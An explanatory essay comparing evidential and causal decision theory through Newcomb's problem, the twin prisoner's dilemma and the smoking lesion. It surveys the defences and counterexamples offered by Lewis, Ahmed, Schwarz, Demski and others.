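# The failures of evidential decision theory compared with those of causal decision theory in Newcomb-style problems

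## The two theories and Newcomb's problem

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are rival accounts of how a rational agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. Under EDT, an agent takes the action it would most like to learn it had taken, while under CDT it takes the action with the best expected effects. The two agree in most everyday decisions, since an action is usually good news only because of its effects. They disagree when an action is evidence about something it cannot affect. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

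### Actions, states and outcomes

A decision problem consists of actions, states and outcomes. Actions are the things the agent can do now. States are ways the world might be, exactly one of which is actual. An action and a state together produce an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Probability here means the agent's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1.

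The difficulty is choosing the right probabilities. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that whether she is going to pass or fail, studying costs her some fun for nothing, so she should not study. She ignores the fact that studying makes her more likely to pass. Suppose she values passing without study at 5, passing with study at 1, failing without study at −2 and failing with study at −8. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, compared with −0.6 for not studying.

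The 90% and 20% are conditional probabilities. The probability of a state K conditional on an action A, written P(K|A), is the probability that K and A are both true divided by the probability that A is true. It measures how far A is evidence for K, whether or not A causes K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, although the first toss has no influence on the second. The student's probabilities reflect the effect of studying, whereas the coin's reflect only what one toss indicates about another. EDT and CDT differ over whether an agent should count a connection like the coin's when choosing.

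### The two formulas

Let K stand for a background state, meaning a way the world might be that the present action cannot causally affect. Let u(A,K) be the utility of taking action A when K is the actual state. The two theories then score an action as follows, where Σ means a sum over all the background states:

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K|A) × u(A,K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A,K)

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both score each action and recommend the one with the highest score. They use the same states and utilities, but EDT weights each state by its probability conditional on the action, while CDT weights it by its unconditional probability. Gallow gives the rules in nearly this form in a review of *Newcomb's Problem*, a 2018 essay collection edited by Arif Ahmed.

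The student's "I will pass" is not a background state, because studying affects it. A suitable list of states would describe how her result depends on what she does, which the philosopher David Lewis called "dependency hypotheses". She might assign a 20% probability to passing either way, 70% to passing only if she studies, and 10% to failing either way. If her choice is no evidence about which of these is true, then P(K|A) equals P(K), and both formulas give the earlier answers of 0.1 and −0.6. This is the normal situation, which is why the two theories agree about most decisions. If the outcome still depends partly on chance once the background state is given, u(A,K) is an average over the possible outcomes, as in Brian Skyrms's version of CDT.

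CDT has other formulations. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, following a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker, used the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then K would hold". When the agent cannot affect K, this equals the probability of K. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions give equivalent recommendations in cases that meet their shared assumptions.

### Newcomb's problem

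*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she forecast one-boxing and left it empty if she forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, including that nothing they do now can change what is in the box.

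Schmidtz and Wright (2008) note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that in Nozick's original version, both boxes were opaque and the agent had "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Making one box transparent and giving the predictor's accuracy as a percentage simplifies the calculation without changing the problem's structure.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
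| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the agent's utility is proportional to money. Under EDT, one-boxing makes it 99% probable that the box is full and two-boxing makes it 99% probable that the box is empty:

V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, by a wide margin. Under CDT, the agent has some probability p that the box is full, and that probability is the same for both actions:

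U(one-boxing) = 1,000,000p

U(two-boxing) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the value of p, so an agent should two-box whether they are nearly certain that the box is empty or nearly certain that it is full.

The result holds for every p because two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing, meaning it does better in every background state. This dominance can disappear when a table's columns aren't background states. Schmidtz and Wright draw up a second table for the same problem, with the columns "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither action is better in both columns. But these columns aren't background states, because the agent's choice influences whether the predictor is correct. If the predictor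 forecast two-boxing, taking both boxes makes the forecast right and taking one makes it wrong. Putting the plain 99% into CDT's formula with these columns would repeat the student's mistake. EDT gives the same answer with either table because its conditional probabilities adjust to the columns.

EDT's calculation requires the probability of each forecast given each action, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time overall may not be 99% accurate for each action. If 99% of people two-box, a predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everyone is right 99% of the time, yet one-boxing is no evidence that the opaque box contains a million. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with a related warning that the probability of one-boxing given a forecast of one-boxing can differ from the probability of that forecast given one-boxing.

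EDT and CDT disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. Suppose her reliability is r for both actions. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000r and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. One-boxing is therefore worth more when r is above 50.05%. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) gives the general condition, which allows her reliability to differ between people who take the thousand and people who decline it. The theories disagree if the average of the two reliabilities is greater than (1 + s)/2, where s is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. Here s is 0.001, so the threshold is again 50.05%.

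Some philosophers find one-boxing obviously correct when the predictor is certain to be right, since the choice then looks like one between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Defenders of CDT reply that taking both boxes still yields $1,000 more, whatever the opaque box contains. CDT's formula compares the two actions without using the predictor's reliability, so perfect reliability does not change the result.

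Not everyone accepts the set-up. Gallow observes that contributors to Ahmed's collection use the name "Newcomb's problem" for different decisions. José Luis Bermúdez reserves it for cases where EDT and CDT disagree, and denies that realistic cases meet this condition. Huw Price and Yang Liu hold that the agent should regard one-boxing as causing the earlier forecast, in which case CDT would also favour one-boxing. Reuben Stern argues that a genuine choice may be unpredictable. Gallow replies that unpredictability matters only to a follower of EDT, who should two-box if the choice is no evidence about the forecast. A follower of CDT two-boxes either way. The theories therefore conflict only if the agent has no influence over the forecast and the action is still evidence about it given everything else the agent knows.

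### The prisoner's dilemma with a twin

The two theories can conflict even without a mysterious predictor. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, two people in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis argued that this is two Newcomb problems side by side, and retold it with Newcomb's prizes. Each prisoner may take $1,000 (defecting) or decline it (cooperating). If a prisoner declines, the other receives $1,000,000. So two cooperators get $1,000,000 each, and two defectors get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

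From one prisoner's point of view, this is the table for Newcomb's problem, except that the prisoner gets the million if the partner leaves the thousand, rather than if the predictor forecast that the prisoner would leave it. Lewis argues that this difference doesn't matter to the decision. The forecast does not have to come before the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it. Nor does anyone have to make a forecast, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could justify one. An obvious example is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in the same predicament and seeing what the replica does. Another person in the same predicament is a replica of sorts, though perhaps a poor one, and the 50.05% threshold shows that a poor one may be good enough.

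The clearest case is a prisoner's dilemma with a psychological twin, someone who reasons in the same way as the agent. If the agent is 99% confident that the twin will make the same choice, cooperating has an expected value of $990,000 under EDT, and defecting $11,000. Under CDT, defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating, because the agent has no influence on the twin's choice. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, twins who both follow CDT leave with $1,000 each.

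Lewis compared Newcomb's problem to the prisoner's dilemma in reply to people who refuse to draw lessons from science fiction. Prisoner's dilemmas, Lewis wrote, are "deplorably common in real life". But how many of them make EDT and CDT disagree depends on the payoffs. In Schwarz's version, both prisoners serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. With 80% confidence that the partner will choose alike, the expected sentence is 2.4 years for staying silent and 4 years for confessing, so EDT recommends silence, while CDT recommends confessing. With these sentences, EDT switches to confessing once the agent's confidence falls below two thirds, a much higher threshold than the 50.05% in the standard Newcomb's problem. Two strangers in separate cells might well not be alike enough to reach it.

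Large elections may be a more common example. Gallow, following Ahmed, suggests that a person's decision to vote is evidence that like-minded people are voting too, although that one vote has almost no chance of changing the result.

### Who defends each theory

Modern EDT comes from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Leonard Savage's earlier theory gave each state a single probability, whatever the agent did. Jeffrey let the probabilities vary with the action, which handles cases like the student's well. Nozick's article then presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between that method and the rule of never choosing a dominated action. The main recent defense of EDT is Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014).

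EDT is appealing partly because it requires only conditional probability, which has an exact definition, and not causation, whose nature philosophers dispute. Its defenders also point out that only agents who one-box can expect to become millionaires.

CDT was developed largely in response to Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper published their version in 1978, Skyrms in 1980 and Lewis in 1981, and James Joyce published a book on the theory in 1999. In his paper, Lewis called Jeffrey's theory simple and elegant, but "not quite right". He objected that EDT has the agent manage the news, choosing an action because it is evidence of something good that it does nothing to bring about.

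Another argument for CDT, which Schwarz traces to Nozick, involves a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent can therefore work out this advice without hearing it, and EDT recommends ignoring it.

This argument is forceful, but it relies on the disputed dominance reasoning. Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, explains that both sides accept a rule against choosing dominated actions but disagree about when it applies. Ahmed applies it only if the action is no evidence about the states, while defenders of CDT apply it if the action has no effect on them. The student is wrong on either view, so the exam does not help to decide between them.

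Opinion remains divided. Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### Actions and policies

Some people one-box for a reason that belongs to neither theory. In a blog post, Schwarz describes an undergraduate class that divided over Newcomb's problem. Few of the one-boxers turned out to follow EDT. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also supported one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. EDT does not support one-boxing in that case, because an agent who can see the million no longer needs evidence about it, and $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. The students were thinking about the benefits of being committed to one-boxing.

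This reasoning concerns a policy, not an action. An action is what the agent does on one occasion, while a policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With transparent boxes, the agent might see a million or an empty box, so there are four policies: one-box in both situations, in neither, only on seeing the million, or only on seeing the empty box. With the usual opaque box, there is nothing to see beforehand, so the policy of one-boxing and the action of one-boxing have the same description and are easy to confuse. EDT and CDT both score actions, using the probabilities the agent has at the moment of choice.

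In the original problem, CDT's advice depends on whether the agent can commit before the forecast. Suppose a follower of CDT learns about the boxes before the predictor makes her forecast, and is offered an irrevocable commitment to one-box. As Yudkowsky and Soares say, the agent would gladly accept, because the commitment would cause the predictor to forecast one-boxing. On the figures above, it raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. Without such a commitment, the same agent takes both boxes after the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a consistent position, since it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational when the time comes.

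Critics regard the need for bindings as a defect. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, removes that need by having the agent choose whichever output of its decision procedure would be best. Whether evidence or causation should guide an agent's choices is a separate question from whether the agent should keep to what looked best before it received some information. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, an online essay, classifies decision theories on a separate axis for each question.

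### What counts as a failure

EDT recommends an action that maximizes V and CDT recommends one that maximizes U, so it is hard to say what it would mean for either theory to fail. Critics who say that a one-boxer throws away $1,000 are judging EDT by U, and those who say that a two-boxer throws away a million are judging CDT by V.

More sophisticated arguments for either theory can also give opponents little reason to convert. Schwarz shows that on Jeffrey's account of utility, V(A) is how desirable A is, so a follower of CDT sometimes knowingly picks the less desirable of two actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Andrew Bacon (2022) that agents maximise the expectation of actual value, which Bacon takes to be the basic quantity that should guide action, only if they follow CDT. These results show what the theories commit their followers to, but a defender of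 CDT can reject Jeffrey's account of utility as a guide to choice, and a defender of EDT can deny that Bacon's quantity is the basic one. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis reached a similar conclusion about the one-boxers' favourite argument, which is that they end up with the money, and called the outcome "a standoff".

An argument against either theory therefore needs some further standard, preferably one that its defenders already accept. Philosophers have tried four kinds:

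- Verdicts on single cases. The critic describes a situation in which the theory recommends something that seems plainly wrong. The standard is considered judgement about what to do, and on Newcomb's problem itself judgement is split.
- Long-run returns. The critic compares what followers of each theory can expect to gain over many such problems.
- The treatment of information and plans. The standard here is that a rational agent should not pay to avoid learning something useful, and should not make plans that it can foresee abandoning.
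- Bets that lose money. The critic constructs a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent when offered but together guarantee a loss.

Defenders can contest the standards as well as the examples. Weirich, for instance, holds that we should assess rationality by comparing the options an agent directly controls, and judge a sequence of choices only by judging each choice in it. Someone who accepts this can admit that a series of individually rational bets ends in a loss and still deny that the agent chose badly at any point.

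## Verdicts on cases with a common cause: the smoking lesion

In 1981 Lewis charged that EDT recommends managing the news, but Robert Stalnaker had made much the same complaint in a 1972 letter, published in 1980 as *Letter to David Lewis*. Stalnaker wrote that only "an ostrich" would treat good news of this kind as a reason to act. Such an agent changes the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same.

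In Newcomb's problem, this complaint persuades mainly people who already favour two-boxing, so critics of EDT have looked for cases where nearly everyone agrees about what to do. Most of their examples involve a common cause, one factor that produces both the action and a bad outcome, so that the action is evidence of the outcome without causing it.

Stalnaker's letter contains an early medical example. A man deciding whether to smoke thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition to cancer goes with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. Stalnaker argued that the man should ask how likely he would be to get cancer if he were to smoke, which can differ from the probability of cancer given that he smokes.

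According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, tobacco companies promoted the genetic explanation in the 1950s, when the link between smoking and cancer became widely known. They assumed that people who believed it would carry on smoking. But EDT seems to imply that believers should quit, just as it would if smoking caused cancer, because smoking is bad news about their cancer risk on either account.

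### The smoking lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with numbers, which they credit to Skyrms. In an imaginary world, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking does not cause it. An agent is deciding whether to smoke, and can neither observe nor control whether they have the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to them, even if they die soon, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000.

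EDT also requires a figure for how strongly smoking indicates the lesion. Suppose that half the population has it, and that 90% of carriers smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 90% of smokers are carriers, and so are 10% of people who refrain. The probability of escaping cancer is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108 for a smoker and 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.892 for someone who refrains. If the agent applies these figures to themselves, EDT gives:

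V(smoking) = 1,000 + 0.108 × 1,000,000 = 109,000

V(refraining) = 0.892 × 1,000,000 = 892,000

Under CDT, the agent uses the same probability of escaping cancer for both actions. With half the population carrying the lesion, that probability is 0.5:

U(smoking) = 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 501,000

U(refraining) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000

EDT recommends refraining and CDT recommends smoking. Most philosophers side with CDT here. Refraining deprives the agent of $1,000 worth of pleasure and a piece of evidence about their health, but does nothing to improve their health.

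EDT recommends not smoking even when the correlation between smoking and the lesion is weak. Because avoiding cancer is worth a thousand times as much as smoking, EDT gives this advice whenever the lesion is more than about a tenth of a percentage point more probable given that the agent smokes than given that the agent does not.

### The parallel with Newcomb's problem

Here are the payoffs in the smoking lesion:

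| | Escapes cancer | Gets cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Refrains | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Smokes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The smoking lesion has the same payoff table as Newcomb's problem, with refraining in place of one-boxing, smoking in place of two-boxing, and escaping cancer in place of a full opaque box. Since 89.2% of people who refrain escape cancer and 89.2% of smokers get it, EDT gives the options the same expected values as in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 89.2% of the time. Under CDT, the agent gains $1,000 by smoking, as by two-boxing, whatever the probability of escaping cancer.

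Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must treat the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem alike, by either smoking and two-boxing or refraining and one-boxing. In both, the agent's action cannot affect whether they get the million, only whether they get a sure thousand. Joyce used the parallel against one-boxers. In Yudkowsky and Soares's summary of the argument, refraining from smoking is clearly irrational, and one-boxing is irrational by analogy, because an agent can no more change what is in the box by choosing than give themselves the lesion by smoking.

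Defenders of CDT could therefore use the smoking lesion, where almost everyone agrees that smoking is rational, to argue for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where opinion is split. A defender of one-boxing has to show either that EDT does not really recommend refraining from smoking or that the two problems differ in a relevant way.

### The tickle defence

The obvious way for the lesion to make people smoke is by giving them an urge to, and people can usually tell whether they have an urge. Ellery Eells developed this point into the tickle defence in 1982. According to this defence, agents who notice their own urges get no further evidence about the lesion from their action, so EDT does not go wrong.

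To see how it works, suppose that every carrier feels the urge and nobody else does. For reasons that have nothing to do with the lesion, such as the price of cigarettes, 10% of people with the urge refrain and 10% of people without it smoke. The population statistics are the same as before. But an agent who feels the urge now knows that they have the lesion, and has a 1% chance of escaping cancer whatever they do:

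V(smoking, given the urge) = 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000

V(refraining, given the urge) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

An agent who does not feel the urge has a 99% chance of escaping, which makes smoking worth $991,000 and refraining $990,000. EDT recommends smoking either way. The earlier calculation went wrong because it left out whether the agent felt the urge, which the agent knew.

The urge screens off smoking from cancer, meaning that once the agent knows whether they have the urge, smoking is no longer evidence about cancer. This holds even if the urge is a less reliable sign of the lesion, provided that the lesion influences smoking only through the urge. If an agent with the urge has probability c of getting cancer, that probability is the same whether or not they smoke, so smoking is still worth $1,000 more than not smoking.

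Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, distinguishes naive EDT, in which the agent takes correlations like the one between smoking and cancer at face value, from sophisticated EDT, in which the agent first conditions on whatever explains the correlation. This could be the gene or the urge to smoke (the "tickle") that it produces. Vassend argues that, from a causal point of view, the sophisticated version imitates CDT. A defender of EDT can reply that the agent conditions on the urge because they have noticed it, and that the rule to use all of one's evidence, which everyone accepts, can be stated without mentioning causes.

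Whether the tickle defence also makes EDT recommend two-boxing depends on how the predictor works. If she goes only by whether people feel a pull towards taking both boxes, and the agent can also detect this pull, the choice provides no further evidence about her forecast and EDT recommends two-boxing. If she is instead right 99% of the time even among people who feel the same pull, noticing it doesn't change EDT's calculation, and EDT still recommends one-boxing.

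Eells later extended the defence to the evidence that agents get from watching themselves deliberate, sometimes called a metatickle. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes Eells's claim that EDT gives correct prescriptions if decision makers monitor their deliberation appropriately, for example by knowing their own beliefs and desires. By "correct" Eells meant agreeing with CDT, including on two-boxing. Someone who likes EDT because it recommends one-boxing therefore needs the defence to work in the smoking lesion case and fail in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed takes a position of this kind, endorsing the tickle defence in medical cases but holding that EDT recommends cooperating in some realistic prisoner's dilemmas.

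### Ratifiability

In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey proposed a different remedy, which was that agents choose ratifiable actions. An action is ratifiable if it still looks best on the assumption that the agent has decided on it. The test relies on the possibility that an agent decides on an action but fails to perform it, as when someone decides to smoke but the matches are wet.

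Suppose that the lesion influences what people decide, but that people rarely fail to act on their decisions, and that these failures have nothing to do with the lesion. Then only the decision is evidence about whether the agent will get cancer. Their chance of escaping cancer is about 10.8% if they assume that they have decided to smoke and about 89.2% if they assume that they have decided to refrain, whether or not they act on the decision.

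| Decision the agent assumes they have made | Value of smoking | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| To smoke | $109,000 | $108,000 |
| To refrain | $893,000 | $892,000 |

Smoking is the only ratifiable option, because it is the better action whether someone has decided to smoke or to refrain.

The same ratifiability test makes EDT recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If an agent has decided to one-box, the expected value of one-boxing is $990,000 and that of two-boxing is $991,000. If the agent has decided to two-box, the values are $10,000 and $11,000. Only two-boxing is therefore ratifiable. This result doesn't depend on the agent having an urge, as long as the forecast is connected to the decision and not to slips in carrying it out.

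*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma that Bas van Fraassen used to question that last condition. Twins who are alike enough to make the same decision might also make the same slips in carrying it out. Suppose that their actions match 99% of the time, even given what the agent has decided. An agent who has decided to defect would then regard cooperating by accident as a sign that the twin was cooperating by accident too. With Newcomb's prizes, cooperating is then worth far more than defecting, so defecting is not ratifiable. Followers of CDT would still defect, so Jeffrey's test does not always bring EDT into line with CDT.

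Andy Egan's 2007 paper *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* raises another difficulty, using a case from Anil Gupta. An agent can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or refrain. Because of the way various lesions are distributed, cigar smokers would tend to be better off with cigarettes, and cigarette smokers with cigars, but both would tend to be worse off if they refrained. People who refrain tend to be best off refraining. Only refraining is ratifiable, meaning stable once the agent has decided on it, yet Egan judges it to be the wrong choice.

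### Is the case well posed?

In the online essay *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Demski objects that the original problem does not make sense. The problem assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke than people without it. But if everyone follows EDT and believes the statistics, nobody smokes, so smoking is no longer correlated with the lesion. Without that correlation, smoking is not evidence of having the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking to everyone. Everyone then smokes, and there is still no correlation.

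One could reply that the statistics describe people who smoke on impulse or out of habit, and so may not apply to an agent who decides by calculation. If the lesion affects neither the calculation nor anything that goes into it, then for this agent smoking is not evidence of the lesion. If the lesion affects the agent's desires, the tickle defence is available, at least to an agent who knows what those desires are.

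The lesion could also affect how the agent reasons. In the online discussion *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, one contributor argues that this makes the question ill defined, because the agent may be unable to carry out some strategies. In another, *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, a contributor imagines a lesion that weakens people's resistance and makes them prone to rationalizing. Actively choosing to smoke would then be evidence of the lesion beyond what the agent already knew about their preferences. This contributor thinks the agent should treat the case as a Newcomb problem and refrain. So adding enough detail to defeat the tickle defence may remove the near-universal agreement that the agent should smoke, which was the reason for using the example.

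Demski tries to repair the case by describing agents that all follow the same theory but do not know their own preferences. A factory has built equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, while the other robots value it at −1 because of the expense. Both types value being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The part of a robot that holds its beliefs has no information about the robot's type. The part that makes decisions applies the robot's real preferences to those beliefs. No robot can observe its own calculations, so it has no tickle to notice.

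Under CDT, a smoke-lover smokes, because smoking is worth 10 to it and makes no difference to the hunter. Under EDT, it also has to consider what smoking would indicate about its type:

V(smoking) = 10 − 100 × P(destroyed | smoking)

V(refraining) = −100 × P(destroyed | refraining)

It therefore smokes only if smoking raises its probability of being destroyed by less than 10 percentage points. If all smoke-lovers smoked and no other robots did, any robot that smoked would be certain to be destroyed, and EDT would recommend refraining. If no robot smoked except by occasional random error, smoking would indicate nothing, and EDT would recommend smoking to smoke-lovers.

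The population settles between these extremes. According to a calculation in the comments on Demski's essay, smoke-lovers smoke about one and a half times as often as they would from random error alone. If errors lead 1% of the other robots to smoke, about 1.5% of smoke-lovers smoke. Roughly 60% of the robots that smoke are then smoke-lovers, compared with 50% of those that refrain, and this 10-percentage-point difference exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking. Smoke-lovers therefore almost never smoke, although they enjoy it, and the hunter destroys them anyway.

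Here the correlation holds even though every robot follows EDT, so the repair removes the alleged inconsistency. Demski adds that having the robots choose a policy in advance would not help, because they have no useful earlier standpoint from which they knew less. But Demski admits that this is a bad way to design an agent. In the comments, one reader points out that the robot's calculation is inconsistent, since it treats the robot's type as uncertain when assigning probabilities but uses a smoke-lover's preferences when assigning values.

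The same reader shows that this kind of ignorance can also make CDT look bad. Suppose that smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter is going to destroy and −90 to one that will survive, that refraining is worth 0, and that the other robots never want to smoke. A smoke-lover following EDT reasons that if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover, so the hunter will destroy it. Smoking is then worth 10, so it smokes. A smoke-lover following CDT gives each type a probability of one half, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and refrains. Another commenter thinks that CDT is right here, because an agent that might well be the other type should not take the risk. The robots' ignorance of their own preferences may explain the results in both examples more than either decision theory does.

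### Realistic medical cases

Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* concludes that no realistic medical case counts against EDT. Schwarz's blog post on the relevant chapter, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, disputes part of Ahmed's reasoning. Ahmed's version of the tickle defence assumes that the gene causes smoking by causing a desire to smoke, and that the agent knows their own desires.

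Van Fraassen suggested a case that violates the first premise, in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent's real choice is then between not smoking and trying to smoke. Trying is not evidence of the gene, even if succeeding is, so EDT recommends trying. Schwarz accepts this reply.

Ahmed and Schwarz disagree about self-knowledge. Ahmed, citing Paul Horwich, suggests that agents could not apply a decision theory without full information about their own beliefs and desires. Schwarz thinks this is confused, because decision theory requires an agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility given the beliefs and desires they really have, and someone could do this reliably without knowing what they are. He also thinks it is not unrealistic for people to act on desires they don't know about, as many popular psychological theories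 say they do.

Ahmed's second defence is that an agent who doesn't know about the desire would discover it by deliberating. If deciding to smoke makes the agent confident that they will smoke, it might also reveal the desire, so that smoking would no longer be evidence of cancer. Schwarz objects that smoking is still bad news while the agent is only fairly confident that they will smoke. Once they are certain, they have already made up their mind, and EDT can no longer assign a value to refraining, because probabilities conditional on an action with probability zero are undefined.

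Ahmed also offers an argument with a weaker premise. Suppose the agent knows that smoking is worse news than refraining, and that if they refrain it will be for this reason. Refraining is then evidence only that the agent avoids bad news, not evidence about the gene. So smoking can't be worse news than refraining, and the case is inconsistent.

In response, Schwarz constructs a case he calls Smoking Lesion 2. The gene makes the desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both. Everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know it, slightly prefers smoking to not smoking, and strongly prefers to avoid cancer. Since all carriers smoke, refraining would show that the agent isn't one. Suppose again that half the population are carriers, that 10% of the others smoke, and that the payoffs and cancer rates are the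 same as before. Under EDT, refraining is then worth $990,000 to the agent and smoking only about $100,000. CDT still recommends smoking.

Ahmed's argument doesn't apply here, because an agent who doesn't know their own preferences doesn't know whether smoking would be bad news for them. Demski's objection doesn't apply either. Even if everyone followed EDT, carriers would smoke because their desire to is so strong, and non-carriers would refrain, so smoking would still be a sign of the gene.

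The weak point of the case is its assumption that someone could fail to notice whether they have an overwhelming desire to smoke. Schwarz thinks the case looks coherent, though he is not fully convinced. He also doubts that realism matters much, because EDT is in trouble if it gives clearly bad advice in any case that people can coherently imagine. Ahmed's argument may well show that EDT gives good advice to smokers who know their own desires, but it does not show the same for smokers who don't know them.

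### Binding oneself in advance

A defender of one-boxing can also accept that the agent should smoke but deny that the lesion is like the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares support this position with a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's earlier work. Someone offers a follower of CDT two separate, irrevocable commitments. The first is to one-box, and it takes effect before the predictor makes her forecast. The second is not to smoke, and it takes effect before the cancer spreads.

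The agent would gladly accept the first commitment, since it influences the forecast, but would refuse the second. Being bound to refrain from smoking would leave their chance of having the lesion at 50%, so it would lower their expected utility from $501,000 to $500,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems must differ in a way that matters to the decision.

They cite the philosopher Simon Burgess for the agent's different responses to the two offers, but Burgess is a two-boxer. His *The Newcomb problem* (2004) treats Newcomb's problem as a common-cause problem with two stages. He argues that the agent should commit to one-boxing before the predictor gathers her information, but take both boxes if the choice comes afterwards.

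A later paper, *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012), compares this to the toxin puzzle, in which a person wins a prize for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day, whether or not they drink it. According to Burgess, both problems show that someone can have a reason to intend an action but no reason to do it.

The binding test does reveal a real difference, since the agent's settled dispositions help cause the forecast but not the lesion. But CDT already accounts for this, which is why its followers respond differently to the two offers. After the forecast, a follower of CDT would refuse to be bound to one-boxing too. To show that the agent should one-box at that point, a critic has to show that the forecast still depends on the choice in some sense that matters, even though the choice can't affect it.

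The online essay *Counterfactuals* raises the question of why people imagine Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differently. When they imagine a one-boxer taking both boxes, they tend to imagine that the predictor would have forecast it, but when they imagine a non-smoker smoking, they do not imagine that this person would have had the lesion. Yet the agent's brain causes both the choice and the forecast, much as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer.

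Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides, while the lesion does not. They compare the agent and the model to two calculators working out the same sum. Anyone who supposes that one of them gives a different answer should suppose that the other, if it works properly, gives that answer too. On this view, the forecast depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, and the lesion does not. An agent who follows FDT can therefore both smoke and one-box, a combination that Gibbard and Harper ruled out. However, if a two-boxer rejects this kind of dependence, the binding test gives them no reason to change their mind.

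### What a single case can prove

EDT is meant to apply to every decision, so one coherent case in which it recommends a clearly irrational act would refute it. The smoking lesion is such a case only if the agent should smoke and EDT recommends against it. Nearly everyone thinks the agent should smoke, but there is disagreement about whether EDT recommends otherwise when applied to everything the agent knows. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, both sides usually agree about what EDT recommends and disagree about what the agent should do.

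EDT's defenders could also change the theory to fit the verdict. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test in which the agent picks a feature that matters to them and is correlated with, but causally independent of, their actions, and then holds it fixed. If this shows that EDT would mislead them, they give the feature the same probability whichever action they are considering. In the smoking lesion, the agent would hold the lesion fixed and smoke. But to apply the test, the agent must know what their actions can affect, so the modified theory loses one of EDT's main attractions, that it doesn't rely on causation.

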